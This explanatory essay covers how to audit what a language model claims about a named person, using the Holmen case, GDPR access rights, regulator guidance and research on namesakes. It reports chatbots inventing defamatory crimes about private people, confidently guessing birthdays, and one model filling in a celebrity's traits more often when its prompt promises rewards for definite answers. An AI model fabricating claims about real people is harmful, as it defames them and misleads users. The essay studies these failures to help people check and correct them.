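# Auditing what a language model believes about a named person

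## What it means for a model to hold a claim about a person

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from very large collections of text, much of it about real people, and it will answer questions about almost any name a user types in. Some of those answers are correct, others are made up, and nobody, including the company that built the model, has a list of them. Auditing a model's claims about a named person means finding out which claims it will make about that person and how consistently it makes them, mostly by asking questions and judging the replies.

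### The Holmen case

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian private citizen, was unknown to the public when he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The digital rights group noyb (2025) quotes the full reply in the complaint it later filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. The reply described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the reply, he was convicted of murdering them and trying to murder a third son, and was sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. However, he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap was about right.

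How the story came about is still unclear. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen asked his question in August 2024, after entering his brother's name earlier that day and getting several different stories, all of them false. noyb accepts that those earlier searches could have influenced the answer, but it told The Decoder, for *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, that the chatbot's memory of past chats was off at the time. noyb's search of newspaper archives found no murder case connected with the name. However, it has published only a screenshot, not the whole conversation. It also says that other accounts could reproduce the claim but has shown no evidence for this, and The Decoder failed to get the story again from ChatGPT or from four other chatbots. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*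 notes that the complaint is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

Holmen wrote to OpenAI about the false story and received a template reply. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that its answers no longer describe him as a murderer, but that the false information may still be in the model. Suppose he wanted to know what else a stranger could get from ChatGPT about him, such as an employer, an illness or another invented crime. Because of how a model produces answers, he would have to ask the questions himself, one at a time, and judge how reliable each answer was.

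### From question to answer

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and code that calculates with them. The code splits the user's question into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a long series of calculations, called layers, which produce a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

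Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. A second phase of training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. No one enters a fact about a person at any point. If thousands of web pages give a footballer's birthplace, the weights will probably come to make that town likely after the footballer's name, but they may or may not do the same for a schoolteacher whose birthplace appears on a single page.

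Auditors use these probabilities a great deal, usually as logarithms. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which quickly becomes a tiny number, so researchers add up the logarithms (the log-probabilities) instead. With the sign reversed, the sum is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given everything before it". A lower NLL means the text is more likely under the model. If "Jane Doe lives in Berlin" has a lower NLL than "Jane Doe lives in Stuttgart", the model assigns a higher probability to Berlin, though possibly only because more people live there and more text mentions it.

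Which token the software picks depends on a setting called temperature. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. In an invented example, a model asked where Jane Doe lives gives Stuttgart 60%, Berlin 30% and Munich 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the same scores yield about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they yield about 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token. So at a temperature of 1, the answer would be a city other than Stuttgart four times in ten, and someone who asked only once could easily misjudge the model's usual answer.

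Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully eliminate variation in the answers of models that companies offer over the internet, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The main cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that the server handles requests in batches whose size depends on other people's traffic. The batch size changes the order in which the server adds up numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then change too. Answers in a chat product can also vary because earlier messages and web search results are part of the text the model continues, and because the company may replace the model without the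 user noticing.

### Why there is no record to look up

A search engine keeps an index that maps words to documents, and when a person successfully objects to a result, the company changes the relevant entry. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove specific web addresses from its results. A language model contains nothing that corresponds to such an address, because what it has learned about a person is spread over weights that it also uses for everything else.

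OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases", and its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that they keep no copies of their training data. This is a fair description of the files, but it can mislead, because researchers have repeatedly got models to reproduce passages of their training text word for word, as Staufer recounts. A model can therefore sometimes repeat a sentence about someone exactly, even though there is no stored page to delete. The "memory" page in a chatbot's settings is little help, since it lists what the product has noted from a user's own chats, not what the model associates with their name.

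### Associations and profiles

Without records to count, an audit usually counts associations, which are triples of person, property and value, such as (Jane Doe, residence, Stuttgart). Staufer writes the triple as (h, p, v) and defines personal data in a model as any factual association that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it by querying. An audit must also include false associations, since the worst thing ChatGPT produced about Holmen was false. ChatGPT's answer about him contains two true associations, (Holmen, home town, Trondheim) and (Holmen, number of sons, three), and a false one, (Holmen, convicted of, murder). The auditor can test each association separately with a probe, a prompt written to find out whether the model makes that association.

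A person's profile is the set of associations that a system will produce for them, together with how often and how stably it produces each. The profile isn't written down anywhere, and it has no natural end because there is always another property to ask about. Staufer took 243 properties that apply to people, including occupation, spouse, blood type and "convicted of", from Wikidata, a public database of facts. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) cuts the list to 50 for a tool that lets people check their own names. The tool uses five wordings for each property, and tries each wording with the beginning of the true value and with those of 20 random alternatives. This takes 105 requests for a property with one true value, and 5,250 for all 50. Holmen would need about this many requests for a fairly thin profile, and it would hold only for the version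 of the system he had questioned.

### Stored, inferred and guessed

A model's correct answer about a person may be stored, meaning the model learned it from text about that person, or inferred from other information, such as their name. Staufer and colleagues give examples of both. A model that produces a public figure's full date of birth has almost certainly stored it, because a random guess at the day, month and year would be right less than once in 35,000 tries. A model that gives someone's native language correctly may have inferred it from the name. In Staufer and colleagues' user study, the model's accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name gave away their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for the others.

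When a model guesses a fact about a person, it falls back on a default that it would give for anyone. Asked for the phone number of a person who does not exist, several models confidently began with "+1", the code for North America. Asked about handedness, they answered "ambidextrous", which very few people are. Guesses can also look much more personal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots then gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral thesis, which were all wrong but plausible for someone in machine learning.

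"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' invented answers to two causes. The first is that arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong after the first phase of training will be at least the share that appeared only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong. The second cause is how models are tested. The second phase of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

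The answer Holmen received may well mix all of these. His home town could be stored in the model, or guessed from his Norwegian name, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. The number of children could also be a guess, since having three is not unusual. Or the details could have come from what he had typed earlier that day. An auditor can't tell which from the output alone, and would need comparisons with other names and evidence from outside the model.

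### The word "belief"

In an audit, "belief" means only a claim that the model makes about a person consistently when asked in different ways. By this standard, nobody has shown that ChatGPT believed Holmen was a murderer. The evidence is one screenshot, a run of contradictory stories from the same day, and a failed attempt to reproduce the claim. The answer was still just as damaging, but a person who finds such a claim should know whether it is a one-off invention or a settled association, because the two need different remedies.

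In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) defended using the word "belief" for language models. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may as well call a raccoon's inner state a belief if doing so lets us predict the raccoon's behavior. They argued that stricter definitions would also rule out much of what people sincerely say. They preferred "belief" to "knowledge" because knowledge, on the traditional view, has to be true and justified. The models they tested gave consistent answers to reworded questions less than 70% of the time, and they concluded that models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent". Those models had around 100 million weights, which is tiny by present standards.

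Sceptics object that a language model only predicts sequences of words and so cannot really believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a system was trained for with how it manages to do it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we nevertheless keep track of what is true, at least some of the time, because it helps. A model might do the same in order to predict text. They set four standards for an internal state that deserves the name of belief:

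- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on matters where the model ought to be right.
- **Coherence:** it survives rewording and fits with the model's other beliefs.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on it in producing its output.

The first of these standards does not require every belief to be true, so a model could meet them all and still hold a false belief about Holmen. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that anyone can identify stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, which is a harder problem for an auditor. They want researchers to look at the model's internal calculations. But one method of using those calculations to tell true statements from false ones scored over 80% on common facts, then dropped to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences containing "not".

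More recent evidence favours the behavioural approach. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each case, with 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then used some of the model's answers to estimate a single degree of belief for each case, and tested whether that number predicted the other answers. For the most capable models, the prediction put two cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. This is good support for speaking of beliefs when a strong model weighs a case described in the prompt, but weaker support when the model has to recall a private individual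 from training, which none of the three tasks required. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief shifts as it reasons, so some beliefs are better ascribed to one conversation than to the model as a whole.

### Who audits, and with what access

Someone in Holmen's position, whom data protection law calls the data subject, usually has only the chat product. They see only the text of the answer, normally cannot set the temperature, and may not be able to tell whether the answer came from the weights, a web search or something they typed earlier. An independent auditor, such as a researcher or a technical expert working for a claimant, will more often use the programming interface (API), through which software can send thousands of questions to a chosen version of the model. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, but Staufer and colleagues found that those for chat models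 return them only for text the model generated, so the auditor cannot submit the sentence "Jane Doe lives in Stuttgart" and get its probability.

A regulator often begins with the same tools, but can use its legal powers to demand documents from the company and, in principle, access to the model itself. An investigator who has the weights can calculate the NLL of any sentence, true or false, and examine what happens inside the model as it answers. This requires no legal powers if the developer publishes the weights. Staufer tested models of up to 70 billion weights on a handful of data-centre chips. OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models that run ChatGPT, so Holmen can test the system that called him a murderer only through the chat window, or through the API if he can find someone to write the code.

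## What data protection law lets a person ask for

In principle, Holmen does not have to do all of this testing himself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, lets a person ask an organisation what information it has about them and require it to correct mistakes. OpenAI is the "controller" for ChatGPT, the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. However, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether these rights cover what a model has learned or only the text it produces, so a person who writes to OpenAI can't be sure that anyone there will test the model.

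### The rights and the identification defence

Under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask whether a controller is processing data about them and, if so, get a free copy, along with information about where the data came from, who has received it and how long the controller will keep it. The controller has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complicated, according to *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a guide from CNIL, France's data protection authority. Article 16 lets the person have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain cases, for example when the controller had no lawful reason to use it. Someone who doesn't know what a model will produce about them can't do much with the rights to correction and erasure, so an audit usually starts from Article 15.

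Under Article 11, a controller that does not need to identify the people in its data does not have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. If it can show that it cannot identify the person asking, most of the rights do not apply until that person supplies enough detail to be identified. AI developers have a good claim to this defence, because they train models on huge amounts of text that nobody has sorted by person.

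OpenAI made much the same argument to someone who asked in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which handles most EU complaints about OpenAI, describes the case in its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). OpenAI first sent a copy of the data it held and some information about how it trains its model, but the complainant objected that their data was still not easily accessible. OpenAI then said that it does not link its training data to identities or index it as a search engine would, and that searching for a verified identifier, such as an email address, would not find every mention of the person. It ran the search, found nothing, and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The regulator asked the complainant to say if they were still dissatisfied, heard nothing more and treated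 the complaint as resolved, nearly two years after the original request.

Searching for a person's email address does not reliably predict what a model will produce about them. A web page can describe someone without giving their address, and a model can infer or invent claims that no page contains. The regulator's record includes no test of what ChatGPT produced when given the complainant's name.

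### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A chatbot's answer about Holmen fits this definition fairly easily, but it is less obvious that the model's billions of parameters do.

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that large language models do not store personal data. According to the paper, training turns text into abstract mathematical representations, and the model learns only which tokens tend to go together. *The right of access to large language models* (2024), an article by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, explains that on this view nobody could use the rights of access or rectification against the model itself, only against the output of a product such as ChatGPT. VISCHER thinks the Hamburg paper is wrong, and quotes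 a commentator who called it "results-oriented".

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, give four replies to Hamburg and to Denmark's authority, which had compared models to statistical reports in 2023. First, the format of data makes no difference in law, since a JPEG file can contain personal data although nobody can make out a face in its bytes. Second, a model differs from a statistical report because anyone can type in a name and get back claims about that person. Third, data does not have to be accurate to be personal, so a model's mistakes do not take it outside the law. Fourth, they edited a fact about a person inside GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Before the edit, it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". Afterward it answered "Macron", though a differently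 worded question still produced "Trump".

The editing experiment is the weakest of the four as evidence about private individuals. Presidents appear in a great deal of text, and Nolte and colleagues note that models are more likely to memorise data that appears often. They chose a president to avoid exposing someone less well known and maintain that the argument holds for anyone, but changing the president's name in a model can't show that the model has stored anything about a schoolteacher.

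The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a position between these two in its Opinion 28/2024, holding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. As Nolte and colleagues summarise the test, a model is anonymous only if nobody could use reasonable means to extract personal data that was in its training text, and if its outputs do not relate to the people in that text. Which means are reasonable depends on the cost, the time and the available technology. Audit results are therefore relevant to whether a model is anonymous. If ordinary questions repeatedly get a model to produce someone's real home address, its developer will struggle to argue that extraction is unlikely.

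If Hamburg is right, Holmen can ask OpenAI for its copy of the conversation in which ChatGPT called him a murderer, and can challenge that output, but OpenAI does not have to find out what else the model might produce about him. Under the board's opinion, his request also covers the model unless OpenAI can show that the model is anonymous. Nolte and colleagues consider this "a very high bar to clear", so they think the request would often cover the weights. They suggest that a company could then respond by running its own structured prompts, or prompts from the person, under varied conditions to see which answers recur. It would also have to warn the person that the model's answers may be fabricated and that nobody can extract everything it has learned.

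### What the French regulator recommends

CNIL has turned the board's opinion into practical advice for developers, most recently in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (January 2026). CNIL considers that large language models are generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. It also accepts that a developer cannot currently find everything a model has memorised about someone unless that person supplies more information.

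CNIL advises a developer that still has the training data to look for information about the person there first, and then check whether the model has memorised that information. If the data is gone, the developer can use its knowledge of the sources to work out what kinds of information the model may have stored. For generative models, CNIL recommends a standing internal procedure for querying the model with carefully selected prompts based on what the person has told the developer. CNIL does not specify how many prompts to use or how to judge answers that vary between runs.

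If these tests confirm that the model has memorised data about the person, the developer must say so. A person who asked for a copy should receive the results in an understandable form, with examples of outputs that contain their data. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule memorisation out, CNIL recommends telling the person that it is "not impossible" that the model has memorised data about them. A developer could send that sentence to almost anyone, so a person who receives it should ask which prompts the developer tried, how often it ran them and on which version of the model.

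CNIL also allows a developer to ask the person which prompts they think reveal the memorisation. It suggests asking the model to complete part of an online biography or article about the person. This could work well for a politician with a long encyclopedia entry. It would not have helped Holmen, because no article about the murders existed for the model to complete. He would have had to know about the false story already, and according to CNIL, such a story may come from patterns in other data rather than from anything the model memorised about him.

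CNIL's 2026 advice requires developers to keep less information about their sources than its 2024 advice did. In 2024, CNIL required developers who scraped the web to keep the address of every page they collected, so that they could give it to people who asked. CNIL now says that the GDPR does not go into that much detail, and requires developers to provide only the information they have. A person who wants to know which page a false claim came from may therefore get only a general list of sources. They may also have written to the wrong company, because CNIL warns that an answer can come from a web search or a database attached to the model. If a third party added the database, CNIL says the request should go to that third party.

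### Four ways to answer a request

A company that agrees to test its model still has to decide which prompts to use. VISCHER describes four ways to answer an access request and stresses that there is not yet one correct way.

The company can put standard prompts to the model, such as "What do you know about [name]?" or "500 words about [name]". These take little effort and the company can use them for everyone, but a 500-word answer will leave out most of what the model would output in response to direct questions. Staufer and colleagues' tool prompts the model about 50 separate properties for this reason. Standard prompts can also miss information that the model gives only for another form of the name. When VISCHER asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the birthday of Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who founded noyb, the model gave various dates. For "Maximilian Schrems", it gave 11 October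 1987 in 20 of 21 tries. A company that tested only the short form could wrongly conclude that the model had no consistent answer.

Alternatively, the company can search its logs for past conversations that contain the person's data. VISCHER thinks this comes closest to the purpose of the law, because it shows what the company has produced about someone. It would be the best option for Holmen if OpenAI has kept the conversation. It could also show whether ChatGPT had told anyone else the same story, which he cannot discover by asking ChatGPT questions. But the company may have deleted its logs, and they don't show how the model would answer questions that nobody has asked yet. They also contain other users' conversations, and the company has to protect those users' rights when it hands over copies.

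VISCHER's third option is to let the person write the prompts. People know their own nicknames, former employers and old disputes, so they can ask about things that no standard list would include. They will still miss some things, since nobody in Holmen's position would think to ask about a murder. VISCHER worries that unusual prompts may produce alarming answers that the company's normal use never would. This is a fair concern about leading questions, and the company can address it by running the same prompts with an invented name.

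The last option is for the company to tell the person what the training data contained, or at least which sources it used. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document this, so it takes little extra work. But this information doesn't show what the model will say about the person. A model may learn nothing about someone who appears in its training data, and the murder story about Holmen seems to have had no source.

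VISCHER expects that information about the training data will usually be enough for a first reply, and that companies will rarely have to test a model, with OpenAI among the exceptions. That information is not enough for an audit. Someone who wants a reasonably full answer from a chatbot company should ask it to search its logs and to test the model with both the company's prompts and their own. The tests are needed because logs only cover past use, not what the model could say in future.

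To deal with invented answers, VISCHER also recommends that the company ask each question in several wordings and at several temperatures, and treat whatever stays the same as the model's knowledge. The company can then leave out details that are clearly coincidental, as long as it documents and justifies this. VISCHER reasons that the right of access covers only data that already exists, and that an invention does not exist in the model until the model writes it. ChatGPT gave several different stories about Holmen that day, so the company could class the murder as an invention and leave it out. That would be a perverse result, because he would then see it only if the reply included the logs.

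Other lawyers and regulators think invented answers can be personal data. In its 2024 guide, CNIL says a model's output about an identifiable person may be personal data whether or not it is accurate. Jansen argues that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen gave his full name and home town and read like a news summary, so it should count as personal data on either view. A company that removes such an answer should at least tell the person what it removed.

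### Testing the model only as the company uses it

These options rest on VISCHER's broader argument that a controller need only question a model in the way it normally uses it. The right of access covers data that the controller processes, and on this view a controller processes what is in a model only by prompting it. If a company uses a model to translate letters, any personal data comes from the letters, and the company can reply that the model contains none. OpenAI, which offers the same model as a chatbot, would have to give a different answer.

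This is sensible for the translation company, because Holmen would gain little if every business that translates letters with GPT-4o had to investigate what the model associates with his name. For a public chatbot, the rule makes almost no difference, because its users ask about people in all sorts of ways.

The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a recruitment agency buys access to a chatbot for drafting emails, and its staff start asking it about job candidates. The agency might sincerely tell a candidate that it does not use the model to find out about people, and the candidate would have no way to check. VISCHER says the right of access typically covers a company's chatbot logs, so a candidate should ask for those too and not rely on the agency's description of how it uses the model.

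The claim also has a legal weakness. The GDPR counts storing data as processing it, so if the weights contain personal data, a company processes that data simply by keeping the model. VISCHER answers that data in the weights is not personal for a company that cannot reasonably be expected to write a prompt that would extract it. But Nolte and colleagues point out that the GDPR's test for whether someone is identifiable covers the means that either the controller or any other party is likely to use.

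This matters most for models that anyone can download. VISCHER holds that a website that offers model files without running them is not processing personal data. Nolte and colleagues hold that uploading and sharing such a model is processing if personal data can be retrieved from it. If VISCHER is right, Holmen could send a request only to whoever later runs the model, and he would have no way of knowing who they are.

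### The noyb complaints

Two complaints by noyb could settle some of these questions, but neither had produced a decision by autumn 2026. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. VISCHER guesses that this person is Schrems. OpenAI had refused to provide information about the contents of its models. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement. OpenAI replied to the access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The Austrian authority then decided that the case was not Austria's alone, and in January 2025 Ireland's regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as pending about two years and five months after the filing. Fortune (2024) reports an older complaint about OpenAI, which the cybersecurity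 researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed in Poland in 2023.

The second complaint, Holmen's from March 2025, relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data, and suggested a fine. The GDPR caps fines for this kind of breach at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

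noyb wanted Norway to decide the case itself. It argued that OpenAI's Irish office mostly did sales work and that the real decisions were made in the United States. Ireland took over as lead authority all the same. noyb logged its last update in June 2025 and still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. Even a clear win for Holmen might not help other people find out what a model associates with them, because his complaint is about accuracy and does not invoke the right of access. The 2024 complaint is the one that tests access.

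### The Digital Omnibus

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. This would have helped companies that hold a model but say they cannot extract anyone's data from it.

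The member states rejected that change. The Council of the EU announced their common position in October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", while people keep a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can begin only after that. The current articles apply to requests until the institutions agree.

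Some critics fear that access requests will become less useful. A European Trade Union Institute study, featured on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page in November 2026, concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

### Outputs as evidence in US courts

In the United States, people and companies have challenged false AI claims through defamation suits, where the circumstances of an output can matter as much as its wording. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The conversation was in evidence and helped OpenAI, because it included a warning that ChatGPT could not open the document the journalist had linked to. The journalist also soon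 established that the claim was untrue. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company based its case on Google's AI-written search summaries, which falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it, and on evidence that customers had cancelled contracts after reading such claims. Holmen has a screenshot of one answer, but in a case like these he would also need the rest of the conversation and some evidence of who else had seen the claim.

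## Fixing the person, the system and the list of questions

Whether OpenAI or someone Holmen finds tests the model, the tester has to decide which person the answers should be about, which system to question and what to ask. The answers may still describe someone else with the same name, the product may add information that the model never learned, and the questions may leave out the claim that matters.

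### People who share a name

A model receives a name as text, and many people may share that name. *Namesakes* (2021), a dataset of ambiguous names, reports that Wikipedia has more than 20 entries under "Michael Jackson" and hundreds under some other names. These counts leave out people who aren't famous enough for Wikipedia. If a private person shares a name with a celebrity, the model was probably trained on far more text about the celebrity and may answer about the celebrity instead.

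Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, measured how often this happens. In October 2026 they gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. The models had to label each person's occupation, age bracket and country using only the text. One text read, "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", and the correct label for her occupation was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her an entertainer. Across the texts that gave no such facts, it supplied the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time, the age bracket 15% and the country 7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. When a text stated a different occupation, all three models used the stated one.

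Sharing only a first name or a surname with a celebrity had no effect, and a name one letter away from a celebrity's caused the mistake about 1% of the time. Luna filled in the occupation about 31% of the time for figures who attract steady attention, compared with 7% for people whose fame had lasted a single month. Of the 359 labels it filled in, 354 were true of the celebrity, so an auditor who looks up a strange claim about Jane Doe may find good evidence for it and not notice that the evidence concerns another Jane Doe.

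These figures probably understate the problem for an audit. Wang and Song gave their models a text and an instruction to stick to it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot "Who is Jane Doe?" provides neither.

Researchers often avoid the problem of shared names. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which estimates the size of models from how many obscure facts they know, left out researchers with common names because several people could fit the same question. An auditor studying Jane Doe can't leave her out for having a common name. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), a study of what models recall about scholars' co-authors, included common names but acknowledges that it did not separate people who share one.

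A rare name helps a model less than one might expect. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), a fuller account of the user studies behind the 50-property tool, reports that GPT-4o was right 50.0% of the time for participants who called their name common and 45.6% for those who called it rare. But the participants mostly tested things like gender and native language, which namesakes often share, so the result is little evidence about employers or convictions.

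### Adding context without steering the answer

Adding a detail can separate namesakes. "Jane Doe from Stuttgart" rules out a Jane Doe from Nashville, but Staufer and colleagues warn that the context can also push a model towards stereotypes. A model might name a carmaker as her employer only because many people in Stuttgart work for one.

An irrelevant detail can change an answer. Wang and Song also asked their models to rate job applicants' suitability for leadership on a ten-point scale, based on short notes. They added a sentence about the applicant once briefly meeting a celebrity at an airport. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average rating by 0.19 points when the note contained little else, and lowered it by 0.25 when the note was detailed. The other two models' ratings hardly changed.

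The evidence is mixed on whether context brings out more or less of what a model has learned. Staufer put up to four true facts about a person before each probe, for example giving the rapper 50 Cent's citizenship, birthplace and occupation before asking how many children he has. Every model he tested then ranked the correct answer first less often. He suspects that the extra facts make more answers plausible, which leaves each with a smaller share of the probability. But earlier work he cites found that true facts about a person made other facts easier to extract. An auditor should therefore ask both with and without context.

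The following procedure does this:

1. List every form of the person's name, along with any known namesakes and a few facts about each. *mimeo* (2026), a program that compiles experts' public work, has a similar first step. It runs a web search and asks a model whether the name is ambiguous, and if so makes the user choose a person before it goes any further.
2. Ask each question with the name alone, in a new session every time. This is closest to what a stranger would type.
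3. Repeat the questions with one neutral identifier, such as a home town, and then with a different one, such as a year of birth. If the auditor adds both at once and the answer changes, there is no telling which of them changed it. The identifier must not give away the answer or suggest one. "From Stuttgart" spoils a question about where Jane Doe lives, and "the defence lawyer" invites stories about crime.
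4. Ask the same questions about an invented name with the same identifier. If that person also works for the carmaker, the answer probably came from the town.
5. If there is a famous namesake, add a run that says the person is not the celebrity. A sentence like this brought Luna's mistakes down to zero in Wang and Song's test. Few ordinary users would type it, so these answers belong in a separate column.

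The auditor then sorts the answers by whether they describe the right person, a known namesake, a mix of the two, or nobody in particular. The mixed answers deserve the closest reading, because an answer that gives Jane Doe's real town and a namesake's conviction will look convincing to anyone who knows her.

Asking the model whether it recognises a name is not a good way to sort names. Wang and Song instructed their models not to guess, but the models still answered that they knew of a specific person for 5% to 20% of the invented names. Some of those answers may have been right, because Wang and Song excluded only the names of fairly well-known people.

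Software is not reliable enough to do the sorting alone. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system that collected facts from a model and merged entries that seemed to concern the same person. It merged two different women named Eleonora Gonzaga, one the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino and the other the wife of a Holy Roman Emperor, whom she married in 1622. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, two Claude models judged whether 372 pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person. They agreed on only 42% of the pairs, and the study concluded that a person still had to check cases involving common surnames. These were difficult pairs that earlier automatic checks had left unmerged, but a two-line answer about a private individual may contain even less identifying information.

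### The chat product and the bare model

ChatGPT is a product built around a model. An auditor who uses the API has more direct access to the model, and the two can give different answers. Staufer and Morehouse note that API models have fewer safety filters, so their results may overstate what the chat product would output about someone. A product can also produce claims that the model alone would not. According to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), the Canadian fiddler sued Google, claiming that an AI-generated summary had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender, and ended the case in August 2026. An auditor who questioned only Google's model through the API might never have seen that description.

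Web search makes the biggest difference, because the answer then depends partly on what is online that day. Search can correct a false claim, as it seems to have done for Holmen, but it can also return pages about other people with the same name. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of the question "What is Peter Cusack known for?" with two passages, one about an experimental musician and the other about an Australian rugby league player. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, found that the models of the time often merged such people when given documents about both. Wang and Song's newer models did much better with a single text that stated the facts, but that is easier than sorting out several pages about different people.

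Saved memories are a particular problem for people who audit themselves. If a chatbot repeats a job or a child's name from its saved memories, the user can easily mistake it for something the model learned in training. Staufer and colleagues found that some readers of their work confused the two. Anything typed earlier in the same conversation can cause the same mistake.

A system prompt is the instructions, usually hidden, that the company puts before the user's message. When Wang and Song added a line to it promising a bonus for every definite answer, the share of texts for which Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation rose from 17% to 29%. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project raised it to 26%, presumably because the model's memories of celebrities are nearly always accurate. If a company changes its system prompt halfway through an audit, the answers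 could change by as much even though the model is the same.

Companies also replace models without announcing it, and an API may not serve the model it names. Li cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 APIs offering Meta's Llama models. They compared text from each API with text from the weights Meta published, using about ten samples per prompt, and found that 11 of the 31 did not match. An auditor can do something similar by asking the same few questions, unrelated to the person, several times at the start of the audit and again at the end. If the answers differ by more than their usual variation, something in the system has probably changed.

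| What can change the answer | How to switch it off | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Turn it off in the product's settings if possible, or use the API without a search tool | Whether the product searched, and copies of the pages it cited |
| Saved memories and earlier messages | Turn memory off or use a new account, and start a new chat for each question | The memory settings and the whole conversation |
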